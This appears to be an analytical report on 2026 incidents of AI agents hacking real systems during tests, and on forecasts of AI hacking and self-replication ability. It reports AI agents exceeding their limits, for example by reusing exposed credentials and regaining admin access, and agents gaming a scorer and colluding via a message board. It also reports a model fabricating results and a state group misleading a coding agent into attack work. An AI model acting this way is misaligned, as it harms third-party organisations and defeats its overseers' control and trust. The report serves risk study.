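- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that the models in these cases had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

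Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an article for the news site The Record, that the models in the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents mostly got in through basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The Meta and Google cases show that accidental intrusions are not unique to the training methods of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a breach alone doesn't reveal what a model was trying to achieve or whether it hid anything.

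In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system three months before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, and well before any model met OpenAI's Critical threshold. If autonomous cyber-offence means breaking into a poorly protected system without a person choosing each step, no further model generation is needed. The thresholds that mention hardened targets are much harder to meet.

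### How often it happens

The published counts of these incidents differ by a factor of almost 2,000:

| Set of test runs | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions on real systems | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | – |

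Neither overall rate estimates how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic's 141,006 runs include every one in which Claude might have obtained internet access, so the model may have had no opportunity in many of them. Every agent in AISI's evaluation had an open connection, a hard task and no safeguards against cyber misuse.

The runs also influenced each other, so we can't treat them as independent trials. Four of Anthropic's six runs affected the same organisation, according to the company's breakdown, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Mythos 5's one-in-five rate may therefore partly reflect one agent's discoveries.

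Peer influence was much stronger in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent of them at most. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. The chance that an agent attacked Hugging Face depended heavily on whether it had met other agents that were already cheating. A test of one isolated agent would not measure this effect.

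Disclosure dates are an even poorer guide to how often these incidents happen. Anthropic began searching for such incidents six months after its January case, and two of the three organisations in its first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. The burst of announcements from July to September therefore partly reflects when companies began to look. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

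### Task completion and self-preservation

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all describe models that were trying to finish a task. AISI checked whether its agents had tried to break out of their test environment or attack its other systems, and found that none had. These incidents are strong evidence that capable models sometimes ignore limits to reach a goal. They fit the task-persistence explanation of the shutdown experiments much better than the explanation that models have a drive to survive.

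The Hugging Face transcripts contain evidence against a self-preservation drive. Agents on the message board wanted to run experiments that would probably crash an agent or end its run, so they recruited volunteers, looking for agents that had little of their token budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer reasoned that it could not rescue its own score and decided to run the experiment.

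Some agents hesitated. One tried to delay for two hours and reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. It appears to have gone through with the experiment after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Another agreed to end its run despite having a very large budget left.

Agents' decisions to end their own runs are good evidence that they did not value continuing those runs above everything else, but they don't show how the model would react if OpenAI threatened to delete its weights. Thousands of other copies were still working, so a model that cared about the survival of its weights could have given up individual runs freely. Many of the agents that volunteered also thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Many agents wrote about helping their peers or the "collective", a motive that might also explain why models protected other models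 in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments.

Some of the agents' habits and access outlasted the runs that produced them. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents built from the same research model created a new one within about two days. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier board was in use, and it suspects that training reinforced related kinds of cheating. On 19 July, a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. Both events could happen without a goal of self-preservation, but they leave defenders with a similar problem, because stopping an agent doesn't remove the access it has gained or a habit that training has built into its successors.

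The Hugging Face agents also did something less demanding than self-replication. They put a small program on Hugging Face's servers that relayed their instructions, while the model kept running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by stopping its own evaluations, but it took several days to switch everything off, even though it fully controlled the hardware. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more checkpoint still running.

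### From one espionage campaign to many attackers

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the company's account, published that November and summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built a scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent. It presented the work to the model as defensive security testing, then used the agent against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points.

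Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model often exaggerated its findings or invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The campaign was therefore mostly automated but not autonomous. In a benchmark, a program usually rejects false claims of success automatically, but in a real operation such claims waste the operators' time and may misdirect the attack.

A year later, the number of attackers had grown more than the sophistication of their attacks. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used ready-made scaffolds originally designed for authorised security testing. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most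 prominent of these, Artex. It was reportedly also used in an October attack on the European Commission.

| | Campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Attacks the NCSC reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One state-sponsored group | Criminals and state-sponsored groups |
| Scaffold | Built by the group, largely from open-source tools | Ready-made, from several developers |
| Model | Anthropic's coding agent | Cheap open models, or commercial models through illegal resellers |
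| Scale | About thirty targets | Organisations in multiple sectors; no total given |
| Weaknesses used | Familiar ones | Familiar ones |

The NCSC attributes the attacks largely to the wide availability of scaffolds, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access. Its explanation does not implicate GPT-6 Astra, although the rise began in the month that OpenAI released it. As with the Toronto-led worm, counting frontier generations would miss changes in the availability of tools and models.

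In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended range, in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws. Attackers without access to frontier models could find a model with those results useful against a neglected company network, but it would be of little help in attacking an up-to-date browser. This is consistent with the kinds of attack the NCSC has described.

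### Why harm lags behind test results

Models have improved much faster in tests than real attacks have increased. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The NCSC described an increase in attacks two months later, which narrows the gap, but it gave no figure to compare with the growth in models' abilities.

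The gap probably exists mainly because most attackers don't need the abilities that the hardest tests measure. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new, and that standard precautions could have prevented nearly all of them. An attacker who can get in with a forgotten password gains little from a model that can also build a zero-day exploit for a browser. In these attacks, AI makes searching cheaper, faster and more exhaustive. Frontier models could therefore get much better at the hardest tasks without much effect on the number of attacks, while a cheap scaffold that searches thousands of networks for old mistakes could have a large effect.

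A newly discovered flaw can also lead to a patch instead of an attack. Developers have restricted their strongest cyber models mainly to defenders, while criminals have had to rely on weaker models or illegal access. Defenders will keep this advantage only until open-weight models catch up, and it depends on organisations installing the patches. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, argues that attackers can automate more freely than defenders, because they can easily tell when an attack has worked and a failed attempt does them little harm. A mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect. He therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow.

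Harm also depends on what an intruder wants. The agents at Hugging Face had access that a criminal could have used for theft, extortion or sabotage, but they mostly searched for information about a scorer. A test that counts successful break-ins would score the agents and the criminal equally. The limited damage in the 2026 incidents is therefore weak evidence that models with similar access would be safe if someone with worse intentions directed them.

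Some harm may go undetected. The NCSC described the recent AI-assisted attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so it may have missed quieter ones. It also warned that future scaffolds might prioritise stealth. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, and few criminals would notify their victims.

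## What experts and officials predicted

Researchers, company executives and governments have predicted when AI would be able to hack systems or copy itself without human help, and some of the predicted dates have passed. We can score a prediction only if it names a date and a target that outsiders can check. It also matters whether the target is an ability or the resulting harm, because attackers so far have caused much less damage than one might expect from the best models' test results.

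### Predictions of hacking ability

A survey opened in December 2024 by the AI Digest, a site that tracks AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 sets of answers with what happened. One question asked for the best score on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. The best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual result was 82%.

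Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exact on a hard mathematics benchmark and seven points too high on a software one, so the large underestimate was specific to hacking. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters wrote. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

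Some smaller groups came closer. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff predicted Cybench results particularly well compared with other forecasters, although some staff overestimated progress on other benchmarks. Eight people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined forecast of 70.3%, according to its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. Metaculus users can revise their answers, so these eight may have had later information than most people in the larger survey.

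The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium during 2025. The median answer was 60%, and OpenAI did raise it. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The survey's 60% scores 0.16, and the 85% that eight Metaculus users gave to a nearly identical question scores 0.02. One event isn't enough to tell which group is better at forecasting, since events given a 60% chance should fail to happen two times in five.

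OpenAI made a looser prediction in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025). It reported that capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected later models to continue this trend and was planning as though each new one could reach the High level. OpenAI first treated a model as High two months later, so its preparations were well timed. But it gave no date or probability and did not mention Critical, the level that GPT-6 Astra reached less than nine months after the post.

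The threshold for High was also unclear. OpenAI described a High model as one that could either build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first ability resembles the exploit-building condition for Critical, while a much weaker model might have the second. Someone who predicted in December 2025 that the next model would be High could therefore have meant either of two very different levels of ability.

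Forecasters in a later survey made the same kind of error as the Cybench forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted the longest software task, in human time, that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year on METR's measure. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The increase was 84% of what the median expert had expected over eight months, and it came less than three weeks after the survey opened.

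The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the average since 2019, but METR's data since late 2024 pointed to about four months. The final error will probably be larger. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At the same ratio, METR's 27-hour result from November would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly five hours. This estimate is rough because METR used new tasks for the November result.

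The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that models would reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, models would reach eight hours by autumn 2027. The 2030 date therefore depends on a slowdown, which the experts may have had good reasons to expect.

### Official assessments

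The NCSC uses a standard British government scale that assigns probabilities to words. "Unlikely" means 25% to 35%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%. This should make its forecasts easier to score than most official statements, but the events it predicts are often loosely defined.

In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but almost any rise in attacks would fit the forecast, because the NCSC did not specify how large the increase would be or how to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

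In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely "to 2027" and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion without human direction. The forecast was too conservative about what AI would be able to do, but it may still be right about what criminals and states would do, since none of their publicly described attacks is known to have been both advanced and free of human direction.

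The score depends heavily on which of these readings we choose. If we take "unlikely" as 30% and count the July intrusion, the Brier score is 0.49, which is worse than guessing. If we count only attacks by hostile attackers and none occurs before the deadline, the score is 0.09. "To 2027" could mean either the start or the end of that year.

The NCSC made better predictions about attackers' methods. It expected AI mostly to improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of threat, and the attacks it described in November 2026 used familiar weaknesses. It also expected skilled criminals to get round models' safeguards, adapt commercial security-testing tools and sell the results as a service. Eighteen months later, attackers were using ready-made scaffolds and illegally resold access to models. The NCSC was wrong about who would have the most advanced abilities. It linked better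 zero-day discovery to skilled groups that could adapt a model or build their own, but by September 2026 a general-purpose commercial model could find and exploit zero-days when given a high-level goal.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. It described criminals using AI in cyberattacks and an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But it concluded that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

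That statement described the public record and was not a forecast, and it was out of date within six months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already broken into a real system during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. Anyone who assumes that nothing has happened because nothing has been reported will tend to underestimate what models have already done.

Opinion surveys can become outdated even faster. The survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, so respondents could not have taken it into account. The paper places the incident just after the survey closed, but the intrusion had already happened by then.

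On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed industry expectations and fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence, and adds that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The Hugging Face intrusion began 19 days after the statement, and OpenAI ruled Astra Critical ten weeks after it. The agencies were right to expect rapid change, but they did not define a fundamental transformation, so no result could have proved them wrong.

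CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interpreted the warning more concretely, as a prediction that hacking abilities like those of the leading restricted models would become broadly available to the public within the year. This version is easier to check. By July, the open model Kimi K3 had already given the public some of these abilities, though it was far behind the frontier.

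### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

The NCSC updated its outlook in November 2026, in its annual review and in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers the period to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two developments that the NCSC thinks highly likely by 2028: attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations.

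The ransomware forecast is reasonably clear about the victim and type of attack, but not about what counts as "AI-powered malware". The term could mean a program that runs a model during the attack, which would be a significant change. It could also mean ordinary malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot, which would be difficult to detect and may already have happened. Whether the forecast about states comes true depends on what "routinely" means, because a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used an AI agent for most of the work in an espionage campaign in 2025.

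The NCSC headlined its announcement *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), which is stronger and less precise than the warning itself. The headline leaves out both ransomware and the 10% to 20% chance that the forecast event does not happen. Two years from November 2026 is November 2028, whereas "by 2028" could mean almost a year earlier.

The NCSC may be able to confirm another of its forecasts sooner. It assessed that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The attacks the NCSC described in late November 2026 already looked similar, but the forecast didn't put a number on "at scale", so people could disagree about whether it had come true.

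### Predictions of real harm

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant, which provides a baseline for judging whether the increase becomes unprecedented.

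The clearest forecast of harm to have reached its deadline is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Its 67 forecasters gave a final combined probability of 4%, and no qualifying attack occurred, for a Brier score of 0.0016.

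The result is informative because the bar for disruption was fairly low. A two-hour outage or losses above $1 million could count, and AI-generated phishing messages would have been enough AI involvement. But the attack also needed credible attribution to a state-linked group and public reports of substantial AI use, all within about six months. Attacks by criminals or in countries outside the list of 19 did not count. Poland was not on the list, so the attempted attack on its energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, would not have counted even if it had succeeded and used AI. The 4% was also the last forecast before the deadline, when little time was left for an attack, so it was easier to get right than a forecast made in December.

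The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts to predict the financial losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress was slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it was rapid. Losses had grown by about 27% a year since 2022 and would reach about $27 billion in 2026 at that rate, so the slow-progress forecast is below the trend. The total is a poor measure of autonomous hacking because it includes fraud, and many of the forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised deception to drive the increase.

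The same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event does occur, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The causes forecasters mentioned most often included cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

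### Predictions of self-replication

Far fewer people have made checkable forecasts about self-preservation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the earliest in an April 2024 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* Anthropic's policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous viruses. Amodei said ASL-4 would cover models that were "pretty close" to being able to replicate and survive in the wild, and guessed that ASL-4 could arrive "anywhere from 2025 to 2028".

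The period covered by the prediction has not ended. Models can now copy open-weight models onto easy targets, but nobody has shown that a copy could survive efforts to remove it. Whether that is "pretty close" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic can no longer settle the question with a ruling, because it has dropped both the replication threshold and the later checkpoint. Similarly, a question about AI persuasion in the AI Digest survey became impossible to resolve after OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework.

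Amodei also made one of the few predictions stated in generations. He expected a new generation every four to eight months, and thought agents that could handle long chains of actions, such as a junior software engineer's work, would need "one to four more generations", or about three to 24 months. By February 2026, within that period, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. Whether he was right about the number of generations depends on how they are counted. Claude 3 was the current model when he spoke, and Opus 4.6 came one major version, or six version numbers, later (3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6).

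The AI Digest survey had a related question about OpenAI's rating for model autonomy, a category that included self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance that the rating would rise from low to medium in 2025, and it did, for a Brier score of 0.12. A medium rating falls well short of showing that a model could survive outside its developer's control.

Other forecasters have chosen more concrete events. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimated how likely AI would be to succeed if it tried to gain root control, meaning full administrative control, of its own servers. This usefully separates the chance of success from the chance that a model would try. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes two events that it will grade in 2027:

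- A deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps operating after the original is shut down.
- A cyberattack led by AI obtains all the weights of a leading laboratory's closed frontier model.

The first prediction is the most direct public test of self-replication outside the laboratory. Palisade's chain of copies would not qualify, because the agent was part of an experiment, and neither would the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model kept running on OpenAI's computers. But the wording doesn't specify whether a person may instruct the agent to copy itself, so the prediction could come true without showing that a model is inclined to do so. The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counted 33 as hits, fewer than half, so an event's inclusion on its list doesn't mean the event is likely.

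### Errors in opposite directions

The table brings together the main forecasts. "Too low" means that models progressed faster than predicted.

| Forecaster and date | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, April 2024 | Models close to replicating and surviving in the wild | 2025 to 2028 | Copying shown on easy targets; survival against removal not shown | Open; no agreed test |
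| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 | Best Cybench score by end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 | OpenAI raises its cyber rating to medium in 2025 | 60% chance | Yes | Brier score 0.16 |
| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 | OpenAI raises its autonomy rating to medium in 2025 | 65% chance | Yes | Brier score 0.12 |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027 | Unlikely | AI agents carried out an intrusion during a test; no known case by hostile attackers | Too low for ability; open for harm |
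| OpenAI, December 2025 | New models reach High | No date or probability | High in February 2026, Critical in September | Right direction; can't be scored |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, final forecast before July 2026 | State-linked AI attack disrupts G20 infrastructure | 4% chance | No | Brier score 0.0016 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May 2026 | Best 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |
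| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | AI fundamentally transforms cyber attack and defence | Months | Rapid gains in ability | No measurable target |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Not yet due | Open |

The errors about ability were mostly underestimates. AISI, which has better access to models than almost any other forecaster, also had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time and expected Zero Energy to hold for longer than it did. These forecasts are not independent, because they overlap in period and subject, but together they give good reason to suspect that a typical forecast of hacking ability made before mid-2026 was too slow. Forecasters who relied on long-run averages would have missed the acceleration since late 2024.

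The evidence about harm is much thinner, but it suggests that a forecast of damage in proportion to test scores would have been too high. RAND's forecasters were right to expect no major state attack by July 2026, and experts had not seen exploitation keep pace with the surge in newly found flaws. The comparison also unfairly favours vague warnings, because they can't be marked wrong when the harm fails to appear.

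The record therefore supports moving forecasts of hacking ability earlier, but not moving forecasts of damage by as much. Any correction to the damage forecasts should stay small, because attacks can be reported months late and the deadlines for the most serious warnings have not yet passed. Too few forecasts of self-replication have been scored to know whether people tend to expect it too early or too late.

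## Turning trends into a number of generations

Estimating how many generations remain requires four numbers: how capable models are now, what level of capability would count as dangerous, how fast capability grows, and how often new models are released. The arithmetic is short, but choosing the numbers is much harder, and for self-preservation some of them don't exist.

### From a doubling time to a count

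Suppose the best models have a time horizon of H₀ hours, and the horizon doubles every D months. After m months it will be H₀ × 2^(m/D). Setting this equal to a target of H hours and solving for m gives the wait, D × log₂(H / H₀). Dividing the wait by I, the number of months between one model and the next, gives the count:

generations = (D / I) × log₂(H / H₀)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. The target used here is a working month of 167 hours, one-twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year.

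1. Find the number of doublings. 167 is 6.2 times 27, which is 2.63 doublings.
2. Multiply by the doubling time. At 3.6 months each, 2.63 doublings take about 9.5 months.
3. Divide by the interval. With a new release every 2.5 months, the answer is 3.8 releases. With 13 months between major versions, as between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it is 0.7 of a major version.

The 167-hour target is only an illustration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't define any of their thresholds in hours, and models have already passed the eight-hour mark in METR's template. Nobody has shown that a model with a one-month horizon would be dangerous, or that one with a two-week horizon would not be.

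The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a slower trend stretches it:

| Doubling time | Wait | Releases, 2.5 months apart | Major versions, 13 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, software, November 2026) | 9.5 months | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking, February 2026) | 12.4 months | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 8 months (AISI, hacking, November 2025) | 21 months | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The lower two rows are rough because they combine AISI's rate for hacking tasks at 80% success with METR's starting point for software tasks at 50% success. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that the evidence can't show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold".

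The interval between releases also differs between companies. Release dates collected by Epoch AI show that OpenAI released a model for every decimal from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, so it took seven steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months, or one every eight weeks. Anthropic took six steps from Opus 4 to Opus 5 in 14 months, or one every ten weeks. At OpenAI's pace, the 9.5-month wait contains about five releases instead of 3.8. Releasing models twice as often would double the count without bringing the danger any closer, so a forecast in months is more reliable than one in releases.

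### How errors in the inputs change the answer

Because the formula uses a logarithm, large errors in the starting point or target have a limited effect. If the true horizon is half the reported one, the wait grows by one doubling, which is 3.6 months or 1.4 releases. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the count by 1.7 releases.

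Changing the test can also shift the starting point. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). That increase, with no change to the model, is almost as large as 2.5 months of progress at the latest rate would bring. The revision also shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. On the revised tasks, the trend since 2023 puts the 167-hour target 11 months away, and the trend since 2024 puts it less than eight months away.

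The uncertainty in a single model's horizon can be larger than the distance to the target. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, while only 2.6 doublings separate 27 hours from 167 hours. This uncertainty is too large for the decimal in "3.8 releases" to be meaningful.

The required success rate has a larger effect. Suppose the best models' 80% horizon is now about five hours, a rough estimate from the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons. Reaching 167 hours at 80% would then take about 18 months, or seven releases. An attacker who can choose among thousands of companies may accept a 50% success rate, but one who wants to break into a particular network without alerting its defenders needs a much higher rate.

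It is also unclear whether horizons measured in weeks mean the same thing as horizons measured in hours. Cotra points out that people can hardly split a one-hour debugging job, but they can split a month-long project and usually finish it sooner that way. In an extreme version of her argument, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size by handing pieces to one another. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. At METR's latest rate, models would reach an 80-hour horizon at 50% success in under six months.

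A large search for software flaws is easy to split into smaller tasks, so the 167-hour target may be too demanding for that kind of work. An intrusion is harder to split because each step depends on the results of the previous one, although the agents at Hugging Face did pool their discoveries.

Naam questions the growth rate. OpenAI's data on real internal tasks show that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. If real operations resemble that work more than they resemble tidy tests, the 3.6-month doubling time is too short. The data cover only four months at one company, but they include the messy work that the timed suites leave out.

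Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

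Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this process as a loop. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later. He also notes that some of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which may not happen again.

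A moderate acceleration makes little difference for nearby targets. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours in 8.7 months instead of 9.5. They would reach a full working year in 17 months instead of 22. Forecasters can therefore mostly ignore acceleration when predicting the next few releases, but they need to estimate it when looking two major versions ahead.

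### Why success can jump from one release to the next

Time horizons rise fairly smoothly, but success at a complete attack may not. If an attack has n steps, the model completes each with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt, then:

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

An attack with 32 steps, like The Last Ones, would succeed this often:

| Success at each step | Success over 32 steps |
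|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A modest-looking rise in the success rate on single steps, from 90% to 98%, takes the complete attack from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time. A forecaster who tracked only complete attacks would see almost no progress for several releases and then a large jump.

Real attacks break all the assumptions to some degree. For example, a model can often retry a failed step. One independent retry per step raises the chance of passing each step from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the whole attack from 3% to 72%. This is one reason why larger token budgets help so much on undefended ranges, and why the benefit could shrink on a network where a failed attempt raises an alarm.

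AISI's results also show that the steps aren't equally hard. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. If every step were equally hard, that average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and Opus 4.6 should have completed about one attempt in five. But no attempt got past step 22, and with equally hard steps, ten attempts would all fall short like this only about 2% of the time. A few hard steps probably stopped most of them. In a later AISI test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such a result whether a model lacks a particular hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

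In the chain model, a gain of eight percentage points in success per step could explain much of why GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. Nobody knows how many steps that attack requires, but if it were 32, a model with 91% success per step would complete about 5% of attempts, and one with 99.2% would complete more than three-quarters. Sol may instead have lacked one essential skill or run out of time, in which case its average reliability per step would not explain its failures.

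If Sol failed because it was unreliable, testers could have predicted Astra's success by measuring how often Sol completed each part of the attack. If Sol lacked a skill, its failures would have been little help in predicting how soon a successor would acquire it. In either case, a score of zero on a long test is poor evidence that success is several generations away.

### Counting by ability instead of by release

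A general measure of ability avoids some of the problems with version numbers. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and a model scores higher if it does better on harder ones. Scores can keep rising after models have solved any single benchmark.

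Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index, according to Globaia, a site that charts the data.

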